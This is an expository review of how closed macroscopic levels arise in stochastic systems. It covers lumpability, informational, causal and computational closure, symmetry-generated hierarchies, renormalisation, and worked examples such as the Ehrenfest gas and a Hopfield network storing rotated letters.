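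Rosas and colleagues illustrate lumpability with the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each tick, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, then z falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities depend on how many molecules are on the left but not on which ones. For 40 molecules, the microscopic description has about 10¹² states and the count has only 41, yet simulating the count alone is exact. Simulations of refugee movements can sometimes save computation in the same way, by updating the number of people at each location instead of moving each person.

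Lumpable levels can also nest. Rosas and colleagues consider a walker on a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, where all links within communities have one strength and all links between them have another. The walker's current community is a closed level, and so is the size of that community, which doesn't distinguish between communities of equal size. Barnett and Seth prove more generally that a closed level of a closed level is also a closed level of the original system.

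Lumpability implies information closure, because if every microstate in a group gives the same odds for the next group, knowing the microstate can't improve the prediction. But a level can be closed without being lumpable. Suppose an observer of the four-position dial records only its halves, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The halves are not lumpable, because the present half does not determine the next one, but they are closed, because the last two halves together do.

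A level can form a Markov chain without being closed. Barnett and Seth remark that closure follows automatically, but Rosas and colleagues adapt a counterexample from earlier work. From states 1 and 3, a chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups is statistically identical to a series of fair coin tosses, which is a Markov chain. Past groups give no information about the next group, but the exact state determines it, a difference of one bit. Mathematicians call this grouping weakly lumpable, because it gives a Markov chain for some starting probabilities but not for all. If the system starts in state 1, for example, the next group is certain to be {1, 2}, so the sequence differs from fair coin tosses at the first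 step.

### Prediction, causes and computation

Rosas and colleagues compare closed levels to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They make this comparison precise by defining two further kinds of closure with a tool from computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and use information about their past.

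A causal state is the set of all pasts that lead to the same predictions. In the four-state example, every past that ends in state 1, 2 or 3 leads to the same predictions, so the chain has only two causal states, one for {1, 2, 3} and one for {4}. The causal states and the rules for moving between them form the ε-machine of the process, the simplest model that predicts as well as the full past.

A level has its own ε-machine, which groups macroscopic pasts by what they predict about the level. Rosas and colleagues also define a υ-machine (from the Greek letter upsilon), which groups microscopic pasts by what they predict about the level. A level is causally closed if the states of these two machines match one to one, so that the level's own past reflects every microscopic difference that matters to its future. It is computationally closed if its causal states are groups of the microscopic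 process's causal states, so that one can obtain the level's model by simplifying the microscopic model.

| If a level is… | …then it is also… | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| informationally closed | causally closed | none; the reverse also holds |
| informationally closed | computationally closed | the level depends only on the present microstate |
| computationally closed | informationally closed | does not hold in general |
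| lumpable | informationally closed | the microscopic process is a Markov chain |
| informationally closed | lumpable | the level is a Markov chain, and the microscopic chain is stationary, can get from any state to any other, and has no fixed cycle |

The equivalence of informational and causal closure is the most surprising entry, because informational closure requires only that two amounts of information be equal, while causal closure requires two models to have the same structure. The proof works because the υ-machine is the coarsest summary of the microscopic past that keeps all the information about the level. If the level's own causal states carry as much information, they must make every distinction that the υ-machine makes. Neither model makes unnecessary distinctions, so the two must match.

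The condition on computational closure concerns levels that summarise history. If a level depends only on the present microstate, two pasts that give the same forecast for the microstates must also give the same forecast for the level, so the υ-machine can only merge microscopic causal states, never split them. This can fail when the level also depends on earlier microstates, as a series of fair coin tosses shows. The microscopic process has one causal state, because no past helps to predict the next toss. Let the level be the number of tosses since the last head. This level is closed, since its present value gives all the available information about its future. But it has a separate causal state for each value of the count, and these cannot be obtained by merging the single microscopic state.

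The coin-toss grouping {1, 2} and {3, 4} shows that computational closure does not imply informational closure. That level is computationally closed because it has a single causal state, and merging all the microscopic causal states always gives a single state. But its υ-machine has two states, because an observer of the microstates can distinguish 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Computational closure is also more fragile, because it can depend on the starting probabilities as well as the rules of motion.

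The term "causal closure" should be read with care, because all these definitions start from predictions. Rosas and colleagues say that causal closure supports claims about interventions only if the microscopic description includes everything relevant. If the data leave out some cause, the causal states are only the best guess the data allow. The microscopic description of the Ehrenfest model is complete, so someone who wants to control how many molecules are on the left later can do no better than to set the number there now.

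### Closed levels with nothing in them

Closure alone is too weak to pick out interesting levels. The coarse-graining that puts every microstate in one group is always closed, although it contains no information. The complete microscopic description is also closed with respect to itself. If the microstates are independent random noise, every grouping is closed, because neither the microscopic history nor the coarse-grained one helps predict the future. Seth similarly told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description does not by itself define an emergent phenomenon.

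Noise can also be a closed level within a system that has real structure. Barnett and Seth describe two variables. The first depends on the past of both, and the second is pure noise but still dynamically independent. If the second also includes a fraction of the noise that entered the first one step earlier, it still looks like pure noise on its own, but it is no longer independent, because the microscopic record now helps to predict it. Barnett and Seth consider it a strength that their definition can pick out random components, since a researcher who finds one learns something about the system and may understand the rest more easily after removing it.

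One remedy is to require that a level also predict itself to some extent. Bertschinger and colleagues did something similar with "non-trivial informational closure", which is the total information that the environment's past gives about the system, minus the transfer entropy. According to Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, the original paper suggested that this quantity might capture what it means for a system to model its environment, whatever its internal structure. If we replace the environment with the microstates, the quantity reduces to I(past of Z; next value of Z), the information that the level's past gives about its next value. It is 0.811 bits for the grouping {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and zero for a single group or for noise.

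Rosas and colleagues instead compare ε-machines, which also shows when two levels are duplicates. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy is a closed level that predicts itself, but both have the same ε-machine, so they count as one computation. A level of pure noise has the same ε-machine as a level with a single group, so both count as trivial.

Two cellular automata show how this works. Each is a ring of cells that hold 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule, and the higher level is the ring's parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if the sum of itself and its two neighbours is odd, and 0 if it is even. Each old cell contributes to three new ones, an odd number, so the parity of the ring never changes. If the starting state is random, the parity stores one bit forever. Rule 60 works the same way but adds only one neighbour.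 Each old cell then contributes to two new ones, so the parity is even after the first step, whatever the starting state. Parity is closed under both rules, but it carries information only under rule 150.

Self-prediction excludes the emptiest levels, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones are worth studying. Barnett and Seth add that whether a closed level helps explain what a system does is usually an empirical question.

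### Approximate closure

Exact closure is rare in realistic systems. In the magnet, m is exactly closed if every spin interacts equally with every other, because the chance that a spin flips then depends only on its own direction and on m. On a grid where only neighbours interact, two arrangements with the same m can behave differently. A compact patch of down spins tends to last for a while because most of them point the same way as their neighbours, whereas the same number of isolated down spins soon flip back. Predicting m as well as possible therefore requires some information about the arrangement.

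A small change to the four-state chain gives an example of approximate closure. State 3 now moves to state 4 with probability 0.03 (and stays in state 3 correspondingly less often), and state 4 moves to state 3 with the same probability. For the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the exact state gives 0.714 bits about the next group, and the present group gives 0.702, so the one-step gap is 0.012 bits. Knowing the microstate helps slightly because only state 3 leads out of {1, 2, 3}. But the present group alone still gives 98% of the available information, so it would be odd to say that this level had stopped obeying a law of its own.

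Barnett and Seth therefore treat closure as a matter of degree and look for the levels with the smallest gap. They calculate when exact closure should occur in linear models, where each variable's next value is a weighted sum of past values plus noise. If the model depends only on the previous step, they expect exactly closed levels of every size. If it depends on more steps, closed levels exist only for exceptional choices of the weights. In one test, they built a nine-variable system that depends on the previous seven steps and ran a numerical search from 100 random starting points for each level size. The search found the exactly closed levels they had built in, with two and six variables, and a nearly closed one with five.

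A small gap alone can be misleading, because a level that carries almost no information has almost none to lose. Rosas and colleagues mention that search algorithms for approximately lumpable groupings can end up at trivial levels such as noise, and that researchers have proposed ways to avoid this. It makes sense to report the gap together with how much information the level gives about its own future.

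Measuring the gap from data is harder still. Ten units that are each on or off have about 10¹⁵ possible histories over five steps, while a two-valued level has 32. In any realistic recording, most microscopic histories that occur will occur only once, so each will seem to determine perfectly what came next. A naive estimate of the gap will therefore be large even if the level is closed. Barnett and Seth propose accepting a level as independent if a test finds no significant dependence, but this can err in the opposite direction, because a short or noisy recording may fail to show real dependence.

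The number of candidate levels is also a problem, since there are 15 ways to group four states and 115,975 ways to group ten. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already proposed searching for macroscopic variables by minimising how much the microscopic variables help to predict them. It uses Granger causality, a version of transfer entropy that is based on linear prediction and is much easier to estimate. Barnett and Seth use it too, and *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) notes that researchers had so far applied dynamical independence only to linear systems. Linear models can describe many recordings from non-linear systems such as brains reasonably well, but Barnett and Seth acknowledge that a search limited to linear combinations may miss the macroscopic variables that best fit the non-linear dynamics.

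## How can symmetry generate a whole hierarchy of levels?

Information closure can test any proposed level, but it doesn't identify which of the many possible groupings to try. Rosas proposes a shortcut for systems whose dynamics have symmetries. The symmetries yield closed levels without a search, usually several at once, and the relations between the symmetries determine how the levels nest.

### Symmetries of the dynamics

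A Markov process is equivariant with respect to a group G if

p(g·x′ | g·x) = p(x′ | x)

for every transformation g in G and every pair of microstates x and x′. Here g·x is the microstate that results from applying g to x. Applying the same transformation to the present state and the next one must leave the probability of the step unchanged.

For example, suppose the colours of the painted triangle change over time. At each tick, one corner, picked at random, copies the colour of one of the other two, also picked at random. If only the top corner is black, the triangle turns all white at the next tick with probability 1/3, since this happens exactly when the top corner copies another. The probability is the same if only the left corner is black. The rule treats all corners alike, so all six symmetries in D₃ satisfy the condition.

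The orbits of D₃ correspond to the number of black corners, and the probabilities for the next count now depend only on the current count. Suppose one corner is black. If that corner copies (probability 1/3), it turns white and the count falls to 0. If a white corner copies instead (probability 2/3), it copies the black corner half the time and turns black. The count therefore moves to 0, stays at 1 or moves to 2 with probability 1/3 each, wherever the black corner is.

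The rule also treats the two colours alike, so swapping black and white everywhere is another symmetry. Adding it to D₃ gives a group of 12 transformations with only two orbits: triangles of a single colour and triangles of mixed colours. A mixed triangle becomes uniform with probability 1/3 at each tick, and a uniform one stays uniform.

### Why orbits give closed levels

Take two microstates in the same orbit, x and g·x, and let O be any orbit. The probability of moving from g·x into O is

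Σ p(x′ | g·x) = Σ p(g⁻¹·x′ | x) = Σ p(y | x),

where each sum runs over the members of O. The first step applies g⁻¹, the transformation that undoes g, to both the present and the next state, which equivariance permits. The second step works because g⁻¹ only rearranges the members of O, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. Symmetric microstates therefore have the same chance of entering each orbit. This is exactly the condition for lumpability, which implies information closure. Rosas states the result as Corollary 1: if a Markov process is equivariant with respect to G, the variable that records its orbit is informationally closed.

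The core of this result appears in earlier work. *Fastest mixing Markov chain on graphs with symmetries* (2007) uses the same sum to define an "orbit chain" for a random walk on a network, and different subgroups give different orbit chains. In *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries*, KhudaBukhsh, Auddy and colleagues (2018) prove a version for agents that influence their neighbours, such as people who can infect one another. If everyone is in contact with everyone else, the orbits record only how many people are infected. If all contacts go through one central person, the orbits also record whether that person is infected. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) applies the method to systems that match arriving items with compatible partners. Rosas adds the connection to information closure and a more general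 theorem, and considers all the subgroups together.

### Averaging over the group

The general theorem also covers processes with memory, and it doesn't assume equivariance. It uses the Reynolds operator, which averages a probability distribution μ over every transformation in the group:

R{μ} = (1/|G|) Σ g·μ,

where |G| is the number of transformations and the sum runs over all of them. The average spreads the probability in each orbit evenly over the orbit's members. For example, if the top corner of the triangle is certainly the only black one, averaging over D₃ gives probability 1/3 to each of the three colourings with one black corner. It erases where the black corner is and keeps how many there are.

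Rosas applies this average to the forecast of the next L microstates given the past, with a separate average at each future step. By Theorem 1, the orbit variable is closed if and only if the averaged forecast stays the same when we replace any of the past microstates with others from the same orbits.

The four-state chain from the previous section, with its interchangeable states 1, 2 and 3, shows how the test works. The group that can swap 1 with 4, and 2 with 3, has the orbits {1, 4} and {2, 3}. From state 1, the probabilities of the four next states are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), which average to (1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6). From state 4 they are (0, 0, 0, 1), which average to (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). States 1 and 4 share an orbit but have different averaged forecasts, so the grouping fails. (Only pasts that can occur count, so the grouping can still pass if the chain has been running forever.)

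Theorem 1 nearly restates the definition of closure in terms of groups, because the averaged forecast contains only the probabilities of future orbits. Corollary 1 seems to me more useful, because it replaces a condition on forecasts with one that a researcher can often check by inspecting the rules of motion.

### From subgroups to levels

If a process is equivariant with respect to G, it is also equivariant with respect to every subgroup H of G, so each subgroup gives a closed level too. Let Z be the level that G gives and Z′ the finer level that H gives. By Corollary 2, Z is closed with respect to Z′ as well as to the microstates, so a complete record of the finer level can't improve a forecast of the coarser one. The proof places the gap between two zeros:

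0 ≤ I(past of Z′; future of Z) − I(past of Z; future of Z)
≤ I(past of X; future of Z) − I(past of Z; future of Z) = 0.

Both inequalities hold because one can compute Z from Z′ and Z′ from X, and computing a summary never adds information.

In the triangle, the subgroup that contains only "do nothing" and one reflection gives a level with six states, defined by the colour of the top corner and the number of black corners below it. The next level up has four states, one for each possible total of black corners, and the level above that has two, mixed and uniform. Each level is a coarse-graining of the one below it, and its current state predicts its own future as well as the full colouring would.

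The symmetries of the four-state chain are the six ways to permute states 1, 2 and 3. They form a group with the same structure as D₃, and this group has six subgroups, counting itself:

| Subgroup | Transformations | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | {1} {2} {3} {4} |
| Swap 1 and 2, or do nothing | 2 | {1, 2} {3} {4} |
| Swap 1 and 3, or do nothing | 2 | {1, 3} {2} {4} |
| Swap 2 and 3, or do nothing | 2 | {2, 3} {1} {4} |
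| Cycle 1, 2 and 3 in either direction, or do nothing | 3 | {1, 2, 3} {4} |
| All permutations of 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | {1, 2, 3} {4} |

The last two subgroups give the same level, because cycling alone can take any of the three states to any other. That leaves five distinct levels. In the diagram, coarser levels are higher up, and a line joins two levels if merging groups of states in the lower one gives the upper one.

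```
                     {1,2,3} {4}
             /            |            \
 {1,2} {3} {4}      {1,3} {2} {4}      {2,3} {1} {4}
             \            |            /
                   {1} {2} {3} {4}
```

None of the three levels in the middle row is coarser or finer than another, so the hierarchy can't be arranged in a single order from finest to coarsest. Of the 15 possible groupings of four states, six are lumpable. Symmetry gives five of them. It can't give the sixth, which puts all four states together, because no symmetry of the chain moves state 4.

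A long list of levels can overstate how much structure a system has. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the current value at each of the five levels gives the same 0.811 bits of information about the next value at that level. The finer levels distinguish among states 1, 2 and 3, but the chain picks among those states afresh at every step, so the extra detail is noise. Rosas and colleagues argue that the lumpable coarse-grainings of a system's ε-machine show which computations it performs. This chain's ε-machine has only two states, so by that standard the chain has one non-trivial level instead of five. The triangle has more structure, since each of its eight colourings leads to different predictions.

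The correspondence between subgroups and groupings also appears outside the study of dynamics. In *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction*, Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2023) use it to model how people form concepts, such as grouping the chords C–E–G and F–A–C as major triads. They start from a set of objects and a group of transformations and treat each orbit as one abstract object. A hierarchy of subgroups then produces a hierarchy of abstractions.

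Yu and colleagues also prove that the correspondence between subgroups and levels is imperfect. If two subgroups A and B each give a grouping, the smallest subgroup that contains both gives the finest grouping that is coarser than both. But the transformations that A and B share don't always give the coarsest grouping that is finer than both. In the four-state chain, the cycling subgroup and the subgroup that swaps 1 and 2 share only the transformation that does nothing, which leaves all four states separate. Yet the coarser grouping {1, 2}, {3}, {4} already keeps every distinction that their two levels make. Rosas calls the map from subgroups to levels a homomorphism that preserves the partial ordering and can simplify the arrangement. The map does preserve the ordering, but intersecting two subgroups doesn't always give the level that combines theirs.

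### Levels without a symmetry

Every grouping of a finite set of states consists of the orbits of some group, such as the group of all permutations that keep each state within its own block. Rosas mentions this in a footnote, and Yu and colleagues prove it as a theorem. Having such a group therefore doesn't distinguish one grouping from another. All 15 groupings of the four-state chain have one, including the grouping with blocks {1, 4} and {2, 3}. But swapping 1 and 4 is not a symmetry of the dynamics, because state 4 stays where it is with probability 1 and state 1 does so with probability 1/3. The account's substantive requirement is equivariance, which means that the permutations must preserve the dynamics. Yu and colleagues' abstractions have no corresponding test, because their objects don't change over time.

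A level can also be closed when the dynamics has no symmetry at all. Consider a chain with three states and these transition probabilities:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

From both a and b, the chain stays in {a, b} with probability 0.5 and moves to c with probability 0.5. The grouping {a, b} and {c} is therefore lumpable, and so closed. But swapping a and b is not a symmetry, since a stays put with probability 0.5 and b with probability 0.3. No other permutation works either, because all three states have different probabilities of staying put. (This chain never returns to b after leaving it, but changing the first row to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 removes that peculiarity and leaves the argument intact.)

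Symmetry is thus sufficient but not necessary for a closed level. Rosas states this in another footnote of the preprint, although its main text calls symmetry "a fundamental mechanism". The abstract of the published version, *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction* (Rosas, 2026), uses the more careful phrase "sufficient mechanism".

The same footnote gives lumpability as a necessary condition for closure, but the paper's own definition of closure doesn't require it. The four-position dial is a counterexample, since its halves {1, 2} and {3, 4} are closed but not lumpable. The dial's only symmetries are rotations, which give the grouping into odd and even positions but not the one into halves.

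Looking for symmetries can still be much easier than looking for levels directly. *Markov Chains on Orbits of Permutation Groups* (2012) notes that the standard method for finding the coarsest lumpable grouping takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, which usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. A physicist studying a gas of identical molecules can skip that search, because exchanging two molecules is plainly a symmetry. The advantage is smaller for an irregular network, where finding all the symmetries can itself take too long, as KhudaBukhsh and colleagues point out.

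### Preserved and broken symmetries

Anderson wrote about states with less symmetry than the laws that govern them, whereas Rosas's theorem requires the laws of motion, but not any particular state, to have a symmetry. One system can fit both descriptions. The triangle's copying rule treats black and white alike, yet every run ends with a triangle that is all black or all white. A triangle that starts with one black corner ends up all black a third of the time. Exchanging the colours would change either final state, so each outcome breaks the symmetry of the rule.

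The level that distinguishes mixed from uniform triangles doesn't show which colour is in the majority. The number of black corners does, and it comes from D₃, the group of symmetries that leave an all-black triangle unchanged. More generally, if H is the group of all symmetries in G that leave a given state unchanged, that state forms its own orbit under H. The level that H gives therefore separates the state from every other state that G can turn it into.

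A magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other works the same way. Permuting the spins leaves the "all up" state unchanged, and the orbits of these permutations give the magnetisation, m. Adding the transformation that flips every spin gives a coarser level that records the size of m but not its sign. Without an external field, both levels are closed at every temperature. Cooling the magnet below its critical temperature makes the sign of m last longer. The symmetries of the dynamics therefore guarantee that certain levels are closed, and symmetry breaking in Anderson's sense helps determine which of them carry lasting information.

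Explicit breaking, by contrast, changes the dynamics. If a disturbance reduces the symmetry of the dynamics from G to a subgroup H, Corollary 1 still applies to the levels that come from H and its subgroups, but it no longer guarantees the coarser levels that depend on symmetries in G that are not in H.

In the previous section's version of the four-state chain, state 3 occasionally exchanges places with state 4, so swapping states 1 and 2 is the only symmetry left. The level {1, 2}, {3}, {4} remains exactly closed, but {1, 2, 3}, {4} is now only approximately closed. The departure from exact closure is small because the exchanges are infrequent.

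A coarser level can survive even when the symmetry behind it is broken. Suppose that a corner of the triangle with one black and one white neighbour turns black with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. Exchanging the colours is no longer a symmetry, so it can't guarantee that the level distinguishing mixed from uniform triangles is closed. But a mixed triangle becomes uniform only when the odd corner out copies a neighbour. Both of its neighbours have the same colour, so the bias doesn't affect the probability of this change, which is still 1/3, and the level is still closed.

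### Local symmetries

Exact symmetries of a whole system are uncommon outside physics. *Quasifibrations of Graphs to Find Symmetries in Biological Networks* (2021) observes that biological networks rarely have them, and KhudaBukhsh and colleagues cite proofs that several kinds of large random network almost certainly have none. Fibrations are a more flexible notion. A fibration maps a network onto a smaller one while preserving the incoming links of every node.

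Suppose gene A regulates genes B and C, and C regulates gene D. Swapping B and C is not a symmetry of the network, because only C regulates D. But B and C receive the same input. If they respond to it by the same rule and start with the same activity, their activity will always match, and a fibration can merge them into one node. *Symmetries of Living Systems* (2025) argues that symmetry groups are too rigid for biology and that fibrations explain which parts of a biological network can synchronise.

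Rosas notes that one can treat lumpability as a local symmetry of this kind. In the three-state chain above, a and b have different probabilities of moving to individual states but the same total probability of moving into each group, and closure depends only on these totals. A theory based on weaker symmetries like this would cover more levels, and Rosas suggests it might also allow faster searches. But it would explain less if the only reason for calling the states symmetric were that their totals match.

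KhudaBukhsh and colleagues find levels by treating two agents as interchangeable if the parts of the network within k links of each have the same shape. The resulting levels are generally only approximately lumpable, but the error falls as k grows. When k reaches the greatest distance between any two agents, this local symmetry coincides with global symmetry and the level is exact. In a network with no global symmetry, however, that exact level is just the full microscopic description, so a simpler level comes with some error.

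### Comparison with renormalisation

Physicists already have a powerful method for relating descriptions at different scales, called renormalisation. In a common version, they replace each block of neighbouring spins with a single spin, work out how the new spins interact, and repeat. For a one-dimensional chain of spins, summing over every second spin does this exactly. If K is the strength of the interaction between neighbours divided by the temperature, the remaining spins interact with a new strength K′ given by

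tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

Starting from K = 1, repeated steps give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. The interaction weakens at larger scales, which is why the chain never becomes magnetic above zero temperature. But at the critical point of a two-dimensional magnet, the interactions approach values that further steps leave unchanged, so the magnet looks statistically the same at every large scale.

Rosas sees both approaches as using symmetry to generate hierarchies, but in different ways. In renormalisation, symmetry restricts which terms can appear in the higher-level law, just as the flip symmetry rules out odd powers of m in Landau's formula. In Rosas's account, symmetry determines the coarse-graining. The resulting hierarchies can still look alike. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two chambers, for example, permuting molecules only within separate blocks gives a level that records the count for each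 block, much as renormalisation merges small units into larger ones.

Symmetry and renormalisation can also produce very different levels. Suppose a walker on a ring of 12 positions steps to either neighbour with equal probability. Rotations by a third of a turn are symmetries, and they group positions 1, 5 and 9, which are as far apart as three positions can be. This level has four states and is exactly closed. Renormalisation would more naturally group neighbours, such as 1, 2 and 3. That level is not closed, because a walker at position 2 can't leave its block in one step, while a walker at 1 or 3 leaves half the time. Grouping neighbours is closer to what people usually mean by looking at a system from further away, but symmetry doesn't provide that grouping on this ring.

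Faccin, Schaub and Delvenne (2020), in *State Aggregations in Markov Chains and Block Models of Networks*, obtain levels of this more familiar kind by choosing the grouping that best predicts its own value some number of steps ahead, with a penalty for complexity. On a similar ring, the best short-term groupings are patches of neighbours. Because the ring is symmetric, rotating all the patches gives an equally good grouping. They also apply the method to buoys drifting on the oceans, which have no obvious symmetry. Over short times it divides the sea into small patches, and over roughly the time needed to cross an ocean it finds large regions that match the main circulating currents. This hierarchy comes from differences in timescale, because water mixes quickly within a region and slowly between regions.

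Wolpert and Krakauer (2026), in *The Logic of Emergence*, regard coarse-graining, renormalisation and broken symmetry as tools for special cases of emergence. They seek a common framework in model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal languages relate to the structures they describe. They show that several partial orderings can relate the same set of scientific fields, and that under another relation, which allows cycles, all the fields might collapse into one. Similarly, ordering the levels of the walker on the ring by symmetry gives a different hierarchy from ordering them by spatial scale.

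## How has the symmetry account been tested?

Rosas's theorem has been proved, so no experiment is needed to show that a Markov process with a symmetry has closed levels. Worked cases can still test whether the levels carry useful information, whether familiar macroscopic quantities come from symmetries, how much computation the levels save, and how often realistic systems have the symmetries. Rosas's preprint has two main cases, a memory network and the Ehrenfest gas. The published version adds gene regulation and epidemics.

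### Letters in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is a simple model of associative memory, which can restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Each of its N neurons has the value +1 or −1. Neuron i receives a field

hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the value of neuron j and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. When the neuron updates, it becomes +1 with probability ½[1 + tanh(βhᵢ)]. If β is large, there is little noise and the neuron nearly always takes the sign of its field.

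Rosas arranged 400 neurons in a 20 × 20 grid and stored 24 patterns: the letters G, J and R, each in four rotations and their mirror images. The simplest storage rule strengthens the connection between two neurons according to how often they agree across the patterns, but it works badly when the patterns resemble one another. Rosas therefore used the pseudo-inverse rule, which sets the connections so that, when the network is in a stored pattern, the total input to each neuron exactly equals that neuron's value in the pattern.

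The eight rotations and reflections of a square form a group called D₄. Because the network stores every orientation of each letter, turning the whole grid only rearranges the list of stored patterns, and the connections stay the same. The dynamics are therefore equivariant with respect to D₄. This group has ten subgroups, counting itself, which sort the 24 patterns into fewer and fewer classes:

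| Symmetries in the subgroup | Number of subgroups | Classes of stored pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (do nothing) | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 (all of D₄) | 1 | 3 |

With all eight symmetries, the classes are simply the letters. With the four rotations, they also separate each letter from its mirror image.

Rosas found that levels derived from the symmetries predicted their own values 250 steps ahead better than random groupings of equal size did. The theorem does not imply this result, because it guarantees only that a level's own past predicts its future as well as the microscopic past does, not that either predicts it well. But random groupings are a weak baseline. A stronger test would compare the symmetry-based levels with groupings chosen for their predictive power by another method, such as the one Faccin and colleagues applied to ocean buoys.

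### Recalling one orientation

The dynamics are the same for all eight orientations of R, but a network that recalls R settles near only one of them. If that is the upright R, a quarter turn of the whole grid gives a different state that is just as stable. None of the three letters looks the same after a rotation or reflection, so recalling one breaks every symmetry in D₄ except the identity, while the dynamics keep all eight. Starting the network from a damaged upright R selects the upright orientation, much as a stray field selects the direction of a magnet. If the starting state resembles all eight orientations equally, chance selects one.

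The level that records only the letter counts all eight outcomes as R, so only a finer level shows which one occurred, as with the painted triangle.

Noise determines whether the network can keep a memory for long. The usual measure of recall is the overlap between the network's state x and a stored pattern q, which is the average of qᵢxᵢ over all the neurons. It is 1 if the state matches the pattern, −1 if every neuron has the opposite value, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Coolen (2000), in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks II. Dynamics*, derives laws for the overlaps in very large networks. For a network with the simple storage rule and a few random patterns, the overlap m with a recalled pattern settles at a solution of

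m = tanh(m/T),

where T = 1/β is the noise level. The solution is 0.96 at T = 0.5, 0.71 at T = 0.8 and 0.38 at T = 0.95, and it reaches zero at T = 1. With two stored patterns there are four such states below T = 1, one for each pattern and one for each pattern's negative. They shrink as the noise increases and merge at zero overlap. The overlap is therefore an order parameter, and it vanishes continuously like the magnetisation in Landau's calculation. (The critical noise level need not be 1 for letters that resemble one another.)

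### Overlaps and orbits

D₄ alone compresses the network very little, because each of its orbits contains at most eight of the network's 2⁴⁰⁰ states. Nearly all the compression comes from replacing the 400 neuron values with 24 overlaps, or with overlaps adjusted for the similarity between patterns. The preprint also derives these from symmetry, by identifying the overlaps with the orbits of the group of neuron permutations that leave every overlap unchanged whatever the network's state.

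This step is wrong as it stands, and a network with four neurons and one stored pattern, q = (+,+,−,−), gives a counterexample. A permutation leaves the overlap of every state unchanged only if it exchanges neurons that have the same value in the pattern, so it can swap neurons 1 and 2, and neurons 3 and 4. The states (+,+,+,+) and (+,−,+,−) both have an overlap of zero, but no permutation can turn one into the other, because the first has four positive neurons and the second has two. The network's 16 states form nine orbits but have only five different overlaps. The overlap is therefore coarser than the orbit, so Corollary 1 proves that the orbits are closed but does not prove that the overlap is.

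Coolen distinguishes the overlaps from the sublattice averages. A "sublattice" is a group of neurons that agree with each other in every stored pattern, and the permutations leave its average activity unchanged. One can compute the overlaps from these averages, but not always the reverse. The difference matters more as the number of patterns grows. In Rosas's network, two neurons are interchangeable only if they have the same value in all 24 patterns, so the orbits may give a far finer description than the overlaps.

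The overlaps can still be closed for a different reason. Under the simple storage rule, the field on each neuron depends on the network's state only through the overlaps, and under the pseudo-inverse rule, only through the adjusted overlaps. If all neurons update together, two states with the same overlaps give the same probabilities for the next state, and therefore for the next overlaps, so the overlaps are exactly lumpable. If the neurons update one at a time and the network stores three or more patterns, states with the same overlaps still give the same average change, but the random fluctuations around it can differ. Coolen showed that these fluctuations vanish in large networks if the number of patterns is small compared with √N, where N is the number of neurons. Rosas's network has 24 patterns and 400 neurons, so √N is only 20 and Coolen's result gives little assurance that the fluctuations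 are negligible there.

A larger group can repair the argument when all neurons update together. In the four-neuron network, let Jᵢⱼ = qᵢqⱼ/4. The probability of moving from a state with overlap m to a particular state with overlap m′ is then

exp(4βmm′) / (2 cosh βm)⁴,

which depends on the two states only through their overlaps. Exchanging (+,+,+,+) with (+,−,+,−), and leaving the other 14 states alone, therefore changes no transition probability. The group of all such exchanges has the five overlap values as its orbits. The same calculation works for several patterns, and for the pseudo-inverse rule.

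These symmetries exchange whole states of the network instead of neurons, and the only evident way to find them is to know already which states have equal overlaps. In the abstract of the published version, Rosas describes Hopfield networks as a case where familiar macroscopic quantities emerge from known symmetries. This is clearly true of the letters and their orientations, but the symmetry for the overlaps follows from the fact that only the overlaps matter, which the form of the connections already shows.

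### Beliefs about a hidden state

The theory has a second half, about observers who can't see the microstate directly. A hidden Markov model consists of a Markov chain Xₜ that nobody observes and a measurement Yₜ at each step, whose probabilities depend only on the present state. The observer's belief bₜ lists the probability of every possible microstate, given all the measurements so far. To update it, the observer first uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state, then multiplies each state's probability by the probability that it would produce the new measurement, and finally rescales the list so that it sums to one:

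bₜ(x) ∝ p(yₜ | x) Σ p(x | x′) bₜ₋₁(x′),

where the sum runs over all the previous states x′.

The belief is a complete summary of the past measurements, so the observer can forget them. Most coarse-grained beliefs lack this property. An observer who keeps only the probabilities of groups of states generally can't update them correctly, because the updated probabilities depend on how the probability was spread within each group.

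By Theorem 2, a coarse-grained belief does work if both the dynamics and the measurements are equivariant with respect to a group G. For the measurements, this means that p(g·y | g·x) = p(y | x). The orbit of the hidden state, Zₜ, and the orbit of the measurement, Vₜ, then form a smaller hidden Markov model. The proof applies the argument behind Corollary 1 to the measurements as well. *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) uses similar reasoning for experiments that record only a total over many units. If exchanging units leaves the dynamics unchanged, the total is a lumpable variable.

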